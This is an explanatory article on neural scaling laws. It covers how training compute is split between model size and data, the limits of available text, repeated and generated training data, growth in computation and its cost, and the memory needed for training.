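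Every exponent is positive, so both sizes grow in all six cases, but the balance between them varies widely. It varies even across collections of ordinary text, where DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, measured exponents for N from 0.45 to 0.58. Some of that spread may come from the procedure rather than the text. On the collection where DeepSeek got 0.58, Porian and colleagues got 0.52, and they suspected that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of the data.

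Uslu's team trained networks of 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters in two stages. They pretrained each network on a collection of simulated jets, then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on the task of interest. Here the task was to identify which of ten kinds of particle decay or collision product had started a jet. The team deliberately varied the mix of jets used in pretraining but kept the number at about 25.6 million for every network. The exponents describe how to spend the computation for fine-tuning.

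Without pretraining, the best split was balanced, with exponents of 0.52 for N and 0.48 for D. Pretraining on jets from ordinary quarks and gluons hardly changed it. When the mix also included jets from the decays of hypothetical heavy particles, the exponent for N fell to 0.22 and the exponent for D rose to 0.78. Uslu and colleagues suggest that what a network learns in pretraining can replace extra parameters, so a smaller network reaches the same loss and the saved computation can be used for more data.

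The added jets were more varied and more like the jets in the final task, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. The balanced starting point is also uncertain. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (Vigl, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers from scratch on the same public dataset and found α = 0.44 and β = 0.22, which gives an exponent of one third for N. Its networks received more information about each particle and used a lower learning rate. Such details seem able to change the exponent by almost 0.2, so the shift that Uslu's team measured within one set-up is better evidence than the exact exponents at its start and end. Neither experiment involved language models.

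### What the calculation assumes

The derivation treats every token as new. This was nearly true of the 2022 runs, although Chinchilla trained on its small Wikipedia portion 3.4 times. When data is so scarce that a network trains on the same examples many times, D no longer measures both dataset size and training length, and the formula for computation must also include the number of passes.

Vigl and colleagues trained networks on datasets of 1,000 to a million jets, repeating the data as many times as helped. The loss fell with added computation at the same rate as with fresh jets, but reaching any given loss took about ten times as much computation. The smallest network that could overfit a dataset grew roughly as the square root of the dataset's size. Networks larger than that all reached about the same loss, so a computing budget can be larger than a fixed dataset can make use of.

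The constants also depend on the architecture and how it is trained. Fully connected networks trained on images have an exponent of only 0.35 for N, according to research that Porian and colleagues cite, so their data should grow much faster than their size. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The standard training objective for these models gives enormous weight to passages with very few hidden tokens. Weighting all passages equally made training more efficient and shifted the best sizes towards smaller models, without changing the network.

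The relationships may also deviate from exact power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at their highest budgets, which would mean their rule recommends models that are too large. At very large budgets, both avoidable terms become small next to L∞, so the split between model size and data has little effect on the loss.

The budget covers only training, not later use of the model. Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, but developers who expect heavy use often choose a smaller model and train it on far more text. The calculation also ignores the work of obtaining data. That is reasonable when text is plentiful, but in particle physics each new jet requires a simulation. Vigl's team advise repeating old jets only when this improves the network more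 than spending the same computation on new ones.

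## Whether the growth feeds itself, and what could stop it

The best split of a computing budget does not explain why budgets keep growing. One common explanation is a feedback loop, in which a larger dataset calls for a larger model and the larger model calls for still more data. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. More training data raises the best model size.
2. A larger model makes more data worth having.
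3. Developers can predict the gains well enough to invest in them.
4. Developers can get the hardware and the money.

The conclusion is that model size, N, and dataset size, D, keep rising together. The first two premises are technical, and experiments on text, images and speech mostly support them. The fourth is economic, and the third is partly technical and partly economic, because scaling laws predict the loss but not what customers will pay for a lower one.

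### Why the technical premises only describe a balance

Suppose a developer with a well-matched model and dataset finds ten times as much text. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size for word networks grows as dataset size to the power 0.69, so the best model is now 4.9 times as large. If the number of tokens per parameter should stay constant, a model of that size justifies only 4.9 times the original text. The developer already has ten times, so the growth stops after one round.

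The loop would run by itself only if each round required more growth than the last. Kaplan and colleagues' rule against overfitting doesn't require this, even though it has model size N growing as D^1.35, faster than the dataset size D. The same rule can be written as D growing as N^0.74, and the two exponents multiply to 1. The rule pairs each dataset size with a balanced model size, and a developer can stop at any of these pairs.

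Increasing model size N and dataset size D together takes more computation, so the growth depends on larger budgets. Training computation for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) from the research organisation Epoch AI. If that growth were split evenly, N and D would each grow by √5, or about 2.2 times, a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), also from Epoch AI, reports that the datasets of notable language models grew 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024. The periods differ, but the two rates are close enough to suggest that budgets determine how fast N and D grow.

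If the growth feeds itself, it probably does so through money, because a better model can attract customers and investors who pay for the next one. They may stop paying for reasons unrelated to model size or dataset size. The technical returns also shrink as computation increases. By the corrected 2022 formula, ten times the computation removes only about a third of the avoidable loss.

### Language models since 2018

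The table lists well-known language models. Many recent ones are sparse, meaning each layer has many groups of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Active parameters are those that process a given token.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter |
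|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | all | 1 billion (est.) | 9 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | 11 billion (est.) | 7 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| MT-NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | all | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 4.9 trillion (est.) | – |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 70 billion | all | 2 trillion | 29 |
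| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | all | 16 trillion | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 15 trillion | 22 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | – | – |

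"Est." marks a count the developer did not publish, and a dash marks a missing figure. Most token counts come from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which seems to mix words with tokens, so the earliest ratios could be off by a quarter. The token counts for GPT-3, MT-NLG and Chinchilla come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the count for Kimi K2 comes from Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The sizes of DeepSeek V4 Pro come from a commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

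Model size and dataset size both grew enormously, but rarely at the same rate. From GPT-2 to MT-NLG, the parameter count N grew about 350-fold and the token count D only 25-fold, as developers followed the 2020 advice to build very large models. After the 2022 correction, data grew faster. Llama 3.1 has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on about 50 times as many tokens. Since 2024, total parameters have again grown faster than data. Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1, while most open-weight developers that published a token count for 2025 reported between 13 and 36 trillion.

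For sparse models, the answer depends on which parameters are counted. Kimi K3 has a quarter as many active parameters as Llama 3.1, and Kimi K2 trained on about 480 tokens for each active parameter. Active parameters determine the computation. For Kimi K2, 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOPs, which matches Epoch's list. A model's knowledge seems to depend more on its total parameters. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of specialist knowledge, found that sparse models beat ordinary ones with the same number of active parameters.

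The swings in the ratio of N to D suggest that developers chose it according to the best advice and cheapest design of the time. If growth in each had driven growth in the other, the ratio would have varied less. The record has a large gap, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish either number for their leading models.

### Image models

In the ImageNet contest, the networks grew deeper while the images stayed the same. Outside the contest, image collections then grew quickly.

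| Model | Year | Parameters | Training images | Parameters per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 1.2 million | 50 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 60 million | 1.3 million | 47 |
| ResNet-101 on JFT-300M | 2017 | 80 million (est.) | 300 million | 0.3 |
| CLIP, largest version | 2021 | 430 million (est.) | 400 million | 1 |
| PaLI | 2022 | 17 billion | 1.6 billion | 11 |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 22 billion | 4 billion | 6 |
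| DINOv3 | 2025 | 7 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 |

CLIP and PaLI also process text, and most of PaLI's parameters are in its language part, so PaLI's ratio overstates the size of its image network. As with language models, model size and dataset size grew fastest at different times. Between 2015 and 2017, the number of images rose more than 200-fold while the networks hardly grew. From 2017 to ViT-22B, the number of parameters rose about 275-fold and the number of images 13-fold.

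The supply of images grew because developers stopped labelling them by hand. An algorithm labelled the images in Google's JFT-300M, OpenAI trained CLIP on web images and their captions, and Meta trained DINOv3 without any labels. The four premises assume that this supply is available. If new examples run out, a larger model may still make more data worth having, but nobody can provide it.

### How much text there is

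Language models are closer to that point than image models. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people in four steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages.
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
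3. Only 10 to 40 per cent of this is good enough for training.
4. A model can train on the same text several times, which stretches the stock by a factor of up to five.

Villalobos and colleagues keep a fifth of the text and count it three times, which gives a central estimate of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest datasets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and growth of 2.4 times a year would bring them to about 330 trillion in 2028, the median year in their forecast. They give an 80 per cent chance that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

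The date when the supply of text runs out depends on the ratio of N to D. If all developers trained on five times the compute-optimal amount of text to get smaller, cheaper models, the supply would run out by 2027. If they used a hundred times that amount, it would have run out by 2025.

In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because they put the stock at only 10 trillion tokens, half of it from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than such collections, and that models could train on the same text repeatedly with little loss. The first finding raised the estimated stock fivefold, and the second raised it by another factor of two to five.

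Later figures give a rough check on the 2024 forecast. Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to early 2027. The published counts have grown more slowly, from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 a year later. Epoch also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI has not published that number. Dividing the model's estimated training computation by six times its 5.1 billion active parameters gives about the same figure, so the 150 trillion probably includes every token the model processed, even repeated and generated ones.

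New text arrives far too slowly to keep up. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web grows by at most 10 per cent a year, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes its growth as roughly linear, compared with exponential growth in computation. Much of the new text may also not be written by humans. *Model Collapse* (2026), a blog post by The AI Downside, cites a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship.

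Some kinds of text will run out much sooner. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If that share also holds for the indexed web, it contains about 7 trillion tokens of raw Chinese text, less than half the number Llama 3.1 trained on.

Developers are looking for text elsewhere. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that they have been buying used books in orders of up to a million. At 100,000 words each, a million books come to about 125 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of Kimi K2's training text, so books can improve a dataset's quality but add little to its size.

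When text is scarce, a developer can still enlarge the model without adding data. At the best split of computation between model size and data, too few parameters and too little data contribute about equally to the loss, so even an infinitely large model would remove only about half of the avoidable loss. By the corrected 2022 formula, that improvement equals what a developer would get from 56 times the computation with model and data scaled in balance. Villalobos and colleagues estimate a gain equivalent to up to 100 times the computation, after which progress from size alone would level off.

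### Repeating the same text

Training on the same text again takes more computation but no new data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025, first released in 2023) trained language models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. They varied how much of that total was repeated and compared models trained with the same amount of computation. Up to four passes through the data gave almost the same loss as fresh text. With many more passes, extra computation eventually stopped helping.

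They summarised the results as an effective dataset size, the amount of fresh text that would have worked equally well:

effective size = D·[1 + s·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/s))]

Here D is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes and s is a fitted constant, about 15.4. Four passes are equivalent to 3.7D tokens of fresh text, ten to 7.8D, and forty to 15.2D. No number of passes is equivalent to more than (1 + s)D, or about 16.4D.

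Later experiments suggest that the formula overestimates the value of repeated tokens for large models. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained transformers with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over the same text. They also trained each size on varying amounts of fresh text to find how much would give the same loss. If two passes through 100 million tokens match one pass through 190 million, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

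In the second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The value then fell, fastest when the model had processed few tokens per parameter. After eight passes, repeated tokens were worth nothing or less at 5 tokens per parameter, but still about 0.65 of fresh ones at 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which the effective-size formula cannot account for because it never gives repeated tokens a value below zero.

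The extra loss, compared with fresh text, depended on one quantity:

extra loss ≈ 0.02·z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/D

The loss here is in bits per byte of text. Doubling the model size raises z as much as doubling the extra passes or halving the text, so a larger model tolerates less repetition of a fixed dataset. In separate runs on a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes hardly changed.

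A fixed pool of text limits how far the growth can feed itself, because it puts a ceiling on the useful size of a model. For a pool of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong calculated that the lowest loss comes from a model with 164 million parameters trained for about five passes. Beyond that, spending more computation on either size or passes makes the model worse. More data still calls for a larger model, and doubling the pool raises the best size to 297 million parameters, 1.8 times as many.

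These were small models, all trained the same way, and training methods can move the ceiling. Kim and colleagues raised it by tuning weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task in which the model predicts the next token from a passage with some tokens hidden at random. They estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. Chai and Xiong also found that, with the same model and the same numbers of tokens and passes, replaying each chunk of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out.

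Repeating text during training delays the shortage only briefly. Datasets grow 2.4 times a year, so they would outgrow a fivefold increase in usable text in less than two years, and the 300 trillion tokens already include that increase. Each pass also takes as much computation as training on the same amount of new text. Bryant and Liu worked out how to divide a budget between buying data and training on it. Their formula gives the 2022 split when data is free, and smaller datasets with more passes as data becomes more expensive.

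### Generated text and training by trial and reward

Developers can also use computation to produce training material, for example by having a model write text and then training on it. This can extract more from a fixed dataset, as it did for Kim and colleagues, but a model cannot write down facts it never learned. The AI Downside describes experiments, published in Nature in 2024, in which researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones. Rare patterns disappeared, and the output drifted towards the average.

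An outside check can add information that the generating model lacked. For example, a program can run generated code or verify the answer to a math problem, and the developer can discard whatever fails. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as math and coding, where such checks are easy.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, makes the check part of training. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an update makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model generates its own training tokens, so the scarce inputs are good tasks and reliable scores. Moonshot combined both methods to train Kimi K2, first generating examples of a model using software tools and then applying reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

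Kimi K3.1 Pro improved in this way without growing. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as Kimi K3, and Moonshot made it from that model by large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas of use (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). On Agent Arena, which scores models by how real users' tasks turn out, Kimi K3 led the average model by 0.9 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 5.1 per cent. On *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3. Moonshot also changed some of the layers that compare tokens with one another, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain.

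These methods ease the limit on D, but they depend even more on the same economic premises, because a developer needs computation to generate data. They also have not replaced growth in N so far. Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many total parameters as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* interprets Moonshot's plan as an argument for advancing ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

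Size also remains a good, though imperfect, guide to performance. Across nine open-weight models, scores on *JFinBench* rose with total parameters, with a correlation of 0.82. But one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, beat three models with about a trillion parameters despite having roughly half as many.

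## The cost in computation

The computation needed to train a model, C, is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D (C ≈ 6ND). Doubling either N or D doubles the computation, doubling both quadruples it, and increasing both tenfold multiplies it by a hundred.

Computation grows a little more slowly when model size N grows more slowly than dataset size D. In Baidu's 2017 experiments, the best size for word-level language models grew as D^0.69, so the computation for one pass through the data grew as D^1.69. Ten times the data then takes 49 times the computation, instead of the 100 times it would take if N grew in proportion to D.

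By the same rule, training Chinchilla took 6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) based its estimates on a chip similar to Nvidia's V100, which at best sustains about 12.5 trillion FLOPs a second. At that speed, one chip would take about 1,500 years to train the model, and 6,000 chips would take about three months.

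### When use overtakes training

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N FLOPs. For 70 billion parameters, that is 140 billion FLOPs per token. If people use the model to generate U tokens, its total cost is

6ND + 2NU = 2N(3D + U)

Running the model has taken as much computation as training it once U reaches 3D, which here is 4.2 trillion tokens. N cancels out, so the break-even point depends only on how many tokens the model trained on. A million people who each generate 1,000 tokens a day would take over 11 years to reach it, and a hundred million would take six weeks.

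The real break-even point could be earlier or later. It would be earlier if we counted the user's prompt, which the model also has to process, with roughly the same computation per token. A FLOP of inference can also cost more than a FLOP of training, because chips often have to wait for weights to arrive from memory, and this too would make the break-even point earlier. Counting research spending beyond the final training run would make it later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on computation for research and development in 2024, and only about 500 million of that on the final runs of released models. Including the rest would move the break-even point from 3D to about 30D.

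The best balance between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) depends on how heavily the model will be used. An extra parameter adds 6D FLOPs to training and 2U FLOPs to use, where U is the number of tokens the model processes after training. An extra training token adds 6N FLOPs regardless of use. Developers who expect heavy use therefore often train smaller models on more text.

Suppose a model will generate 12.3 trillion tokens after training. Under the corrected 2022 loss formula, the best split of Chinchilla's training budget is 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion training tokens. Training this model and generating the tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOPs in total. A model with 32 billion parameters and 4.1 trillion training tokens has the same predicted loss but would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, a third less. It trains on about 130 tokens per parameter instead of 18.

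### What Baidu's researchers projected in 2019

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos trained networks for five tasks to learn what hardware future networks would need. They recorded the arithmetic, memory traffic and peak memory use of each training step. In large networks, all three grew roughly in proportion to N.

| Task | FLOPs per parameter per example | Least memory per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 481 | 12 bytes |
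| Predicting characters | 900 | 12 bytes |
| Translation | 149 | 10 bytes |
| Speech recognition | 775 | 33 bytes |
| Image classification | 1,111 | 43 bytes |

The character networks process 150 characters per example, so 900 FLOPs per parameter per example is 6 FLOPs per parameter per character, the same constant as in C ≈ 6ND. The image networks need the most arithmetic per parameter because convolutional layers reuse their weights.

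Each training step reads and updates the weights a fixed number of times, regardless of batch size. It also moves the layers' outputs to and from memory, and this traffic grows with the batch. For the word networks, the weights account for 1,755 bytes of traffic per parameter in every step. The chip needs to do about 20 FLOPs per byte moved to keep its arithmetic units busy. With one example in the batch, it does only about 0.3. With 128 examples, it does about 35 when training a network of 24 billion parameters.

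The researchers then asked how much data and how many parameters each task would need to reach a target error. For words, they worked in three steps:

1. The best loss at the time was 3.37, and the target was 2.48, near an estimate of the lowest loss possible for English text.
2. The loss fell as D^−0.066, so reaching the target takes (3.37/2.48)^(1/0.066), or about 100, times the data.
3. The best model size grew as D^0.68, so the model needs 100^0.68, or about 23, times the parameters.

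The fourth column of the next table shows the growth in computation for one pass, which is the growth in data multiplied by the growth in parameters. The last column shows the researchers' estimate of how long one pass would take on a single chip with unlimited memory.

| Task | Data | Parameters | Computation | Projected parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | ×100 | ×23 | ×2,300 | 23.8 billion | 85 years |
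| Characters | ×971 | ×456 | ×440,000 | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | ×750 | ×90 | ×68,000 | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | ×33 | ×6.6 | ×220 | 727 million | 93 days |
| Images | ×81 | ×12 | ×970 | 732 million | 84 days |

Developers passed most of these sizes quickly. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion parameters, more than any of the five projections. Its 300 billion training tokens amount to about three times the 77 billion words projected for the word network. ViT-22B, Google's 2023 image model, had 30 times the projected parameters and 39 times the projected training images. Training the character network would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, the same as training Kimi K2 in 2025.

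Developers handled the growth in computation mostly by using more chips. Hestness and colleagues worked out how to train a version of the word network in about a week per pass through the data, using 2,048 chips at 14.5 per cent of their arithmetic capacity. But they expected language models to remain recurrent and advised chip makers to design for recurrent networks. Developers instead switched to transformers, which are easier to spread over many chips.

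The comparison tests only the projected sizes. Nobody trained the projected networks, and the models that developers built had different designs and were evaluated on different tests, so it is unclear whether the projected networks would have reached the target errors.

### Does computation grow as the fourth power of performance?

The Baidu projections start from a target error and work back to a size. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, looked for a general rule for how fast computation grows as error falls. They defined performance as one divided by the error, so halving the error doubles the performance. Their theoretical argument has four steps:

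1. Deep networks work best with more parameters than examples, so N has to grow at least in proportion to D.
2. Training cost is proportional to N × D, so it grows at least as D².
3. The typical error of a statistical estimate falls at best as 1/√D, so doubling the performance takes at least four times the data.
4. Computation therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance, and halving the error takes at least 16 times the computation.

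A simulation shows how much more data and computation a flexible model can need. The correct answer depended on 10 of 1,000 inputs. A model that used only those 10 needed 15 examples to reach a given accuracy, while a flexible model that used all 1,000 needed 1,500. With regularisation that pushed most weights to zero, the flexible model needed only 175 examples, but its computation fell much less because it still had to process every input.

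The first step is the weakest, because language models have far fewer parameters than training tokens, and the best size for Baidu's ResNets grew only as D^0.57. The third step gives a best case, and real learning curves are usually flatter. With Baidu's measured exponents for images, computation grows as roughly the fifth power of performance. By the corrected 2022 formula for language models, it grows as the power 5.6 of one divided by the avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about 49 times the computation. The fourth power is therefore a reasonable lower estimate for these cases, even though the first step is wrong.

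### The ninth power on ImageNet

To test the theory, Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers and had usable figures for 51 ImageNet networks. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each network's error against the logarithm of the computation it needs per pass. The slope was −0.11, so ten times the computation went with an error about 22 per cent lower. Computation therefore grows as roughly the ninth power of performance (the inverse of error), with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 13.9. Halving the error would take about 500 times the computation.

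The result is fragile for several reasons:

- **It measures something else.** The theory is about total training cost as the dataset grows. The regression uses the computation for one pass through a network, and most ImageNet networks trained on the same 1.2 million images.
- **The direction of the fit matters.** Computation explained only 43 per cent of the variation in performance. If the researchers had predicted computation from error instead, the same 51 networks would have given a power of about 4 (0.43 divided by 0.11).
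- **Some of the data are estimates.** When a paper gave only the number of parameters, they estimated the computation from it. AlexNet and ResNet-152 have about the same number of parameters but differ 16-fold in arithmetic.
- **Other things improved too.** Adding the year of publication to the regression raised the explained variation to 55 per cent. Three years of better methods were worth about as much as ten times the computation.

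Thompson and colleagues also fitted only the best networks at each level of computation, which gave a power of 11. For other tasks, they used the total capacity of the training hardware, which more papers report. The power was 7.7 for question answering and about 50 for object detection, translation and named-entity recognition. The powers near 50 are better read as a sign that hardware explained little of the progress on those tasks, each of which had only 13 to 33 data points. Taken literally, a power of 50 would mean that doubling the performance takes about 10^15 times the computation.

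A power law and an exponential curve fitted the data about equally well, but the projected computation for an ImageNet error of 1 per cent was 10^37 FLOPs with the power law and 10^129 with the exponential.

A single power also hides the diminishing returns that training times for ResNets show. *Efficient Methods and Hardware for Deep Learning* (Han, 2017), a Stanford lecture, lists times on four M40 GPUs, which Nvidia released in 2015. The errors it lists appear to be top-5.

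| Layers | Training time | Error | Error cut per extra day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.5 days | 10.76% | – |
| 50 | 5 days | 7.02% | 1.5 points |
| 101 | 1 week | 6.21% | 0.4 points |
| 152 | 1.5 weeks | 6.16% | 0.01 points |

As networks grew from 18 to 152 layers, training time rose as the 2.6th power of performance. Between 101 and 152 layers, the exponent was about 50. All the networks trained on the same images, so the 152-layer network took 50% longer to train than the 101-layer one but performed almost no better, as one would expect when a model outgrows its data.

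Matching an old result, by contrast, became much cheaper. A contest run by Stanford's DAWN project required entrants to train a network to 93 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. In October 2017, training a ResNet-152 to that accuracy took ten days and cost 1,113 dollars. In March 2020, Alibaba reached it with a ResNet-50 in 22 minutes for 7.43 dollars. Newer chips, a smaller network and better training methods all contributed.

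### How the warning has fared

Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". They projected that reducing the ImageNet top-1 error from 11.5 to 5 per cent would take about 10^28 FLOPs and 100 billion dollars, and they did not expect anyone to spend that much.

Developers have so far kept using more computation. Epoch AI's estimates, charted by Our World in Data, put the training computation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs. That is 1,600 times as much as Chinchilla and within a factor of 11 of the 2020 projection. At recent growth rates, the largest training runs would reach 10^28 FLOPs in about a year and a half. These figures are for language models, so they do not show that the same computation would reduce the ImageNet error to 5 per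 cent. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

The table shows how fast computation and its costs are growing.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, leading language models | ×5 | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | ×3.5 | recent trend |
| Length of training runs | ×1.4 | since 2020 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | ×1.49 | since 2023 |
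| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | ×2.5 | since 2024 |

The figures come from Epoch AI, which gives a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for training computation. The first four are consistent with one another. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as it did a year earlier, and developers spend 3.5 times as many dollars, so training computation grows about 5 times a year. Most of the growth therefore comes from larger budgets and only a small part from better chips, and that part of the 2020 warning has proved correct.

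Developers spend the money on more chips and longer runs, but longer runs will probably stop helping soon. Epoch AI argues that a developer does better to wait for faster chips and better algorithms than to start a run longer than about nine months. It expects the leading runs to reach that length around 2027, though it could happen anytime from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

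More chips need more electric power. The capacity of the data centres that OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Epoch AI now makes a version of Thompson's argument with a later date. OpenAI has increased its computing power about fourfold a year, while the world's total has grown about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the total and kept up that pace, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output.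 Fourfold growth would then require more than doubling that spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

The 2020 warning was thus too early, and it underestimated how much investors would pay. The limit it described still exists, because computation can grow much faster than chip prices fall only if budgets keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, training computation would grow about 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves. If that growth were split evenly between N and D, each would grow by about 22 per cent a year, compared with about 120 per cent now.

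### How much computation goes to use

Inference takes a large and probably growing share of computation, but nobody has published a reliable total. The best figures are for single companies. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars on computation for training and research in 2025 and about 2.7 billion on inference, so inference made up about 40 per cent of the combined spending.

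Claims for 2026 are higher. *La inferencia de IA ya gasta más que el entrenamiento* (Alcolea, 2026) reported in August that the industry was spending more on inference than on training. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) puts inference at two thirds of AI workloads, but the figure comes from Positron AI, which sells inference servers and benefits if customers believe it.

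According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which generate long chains of text and actions, grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Demand for tokens seems to be growing even faster, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Reinforcement learning includes some of the same computation as using the model, because the model generates much of its own training text. Generating a token takes 2N FLOPs and training on it once takes another 6N, so the total is 8N, a third more than for a token of existing text. If the developer discards three out of every four attempts, the total rises to 14N for each token used in training.

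## The cost in memory

A developer can make up for a shortage of computing power by training for longer, but cannot train a model at all without enough memory. The chip needs quick access to every weight and, during training, to several more numbers per weight. Memory use therefore grows with the number of parameters, N, but hardly depends on the dataset size, D, because training on more data uses the same memory for longer.

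Memory is limited by its capacity, which is the number of bytes it can hold, and its bandwidth, which is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from it or write to it. Nvidia's A100 GPU, for example, holds 80 gigabytes (GB) and can move at most about 2 terabytes (TB) a second. Even a model that fits in memory can run slowly, because the chip's arithmetic units may spend most of their time waiting for weights.

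### What training holds in memory

Large models usually train with 2-byte numbers, which chips process faster than 4-byte ones. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient. But 2-byte numbers are accurate to only about 0.05 per cent, according to Han, so an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Training therefore also keeps a 4-byte copy of every weight and applies the updates to that copy. The optimiser Adam needs two more 4-byte numbers per parameter, a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square.

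Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, calculated that these total 16 bytes per parameter. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, applied this count to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 4-byte copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
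| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
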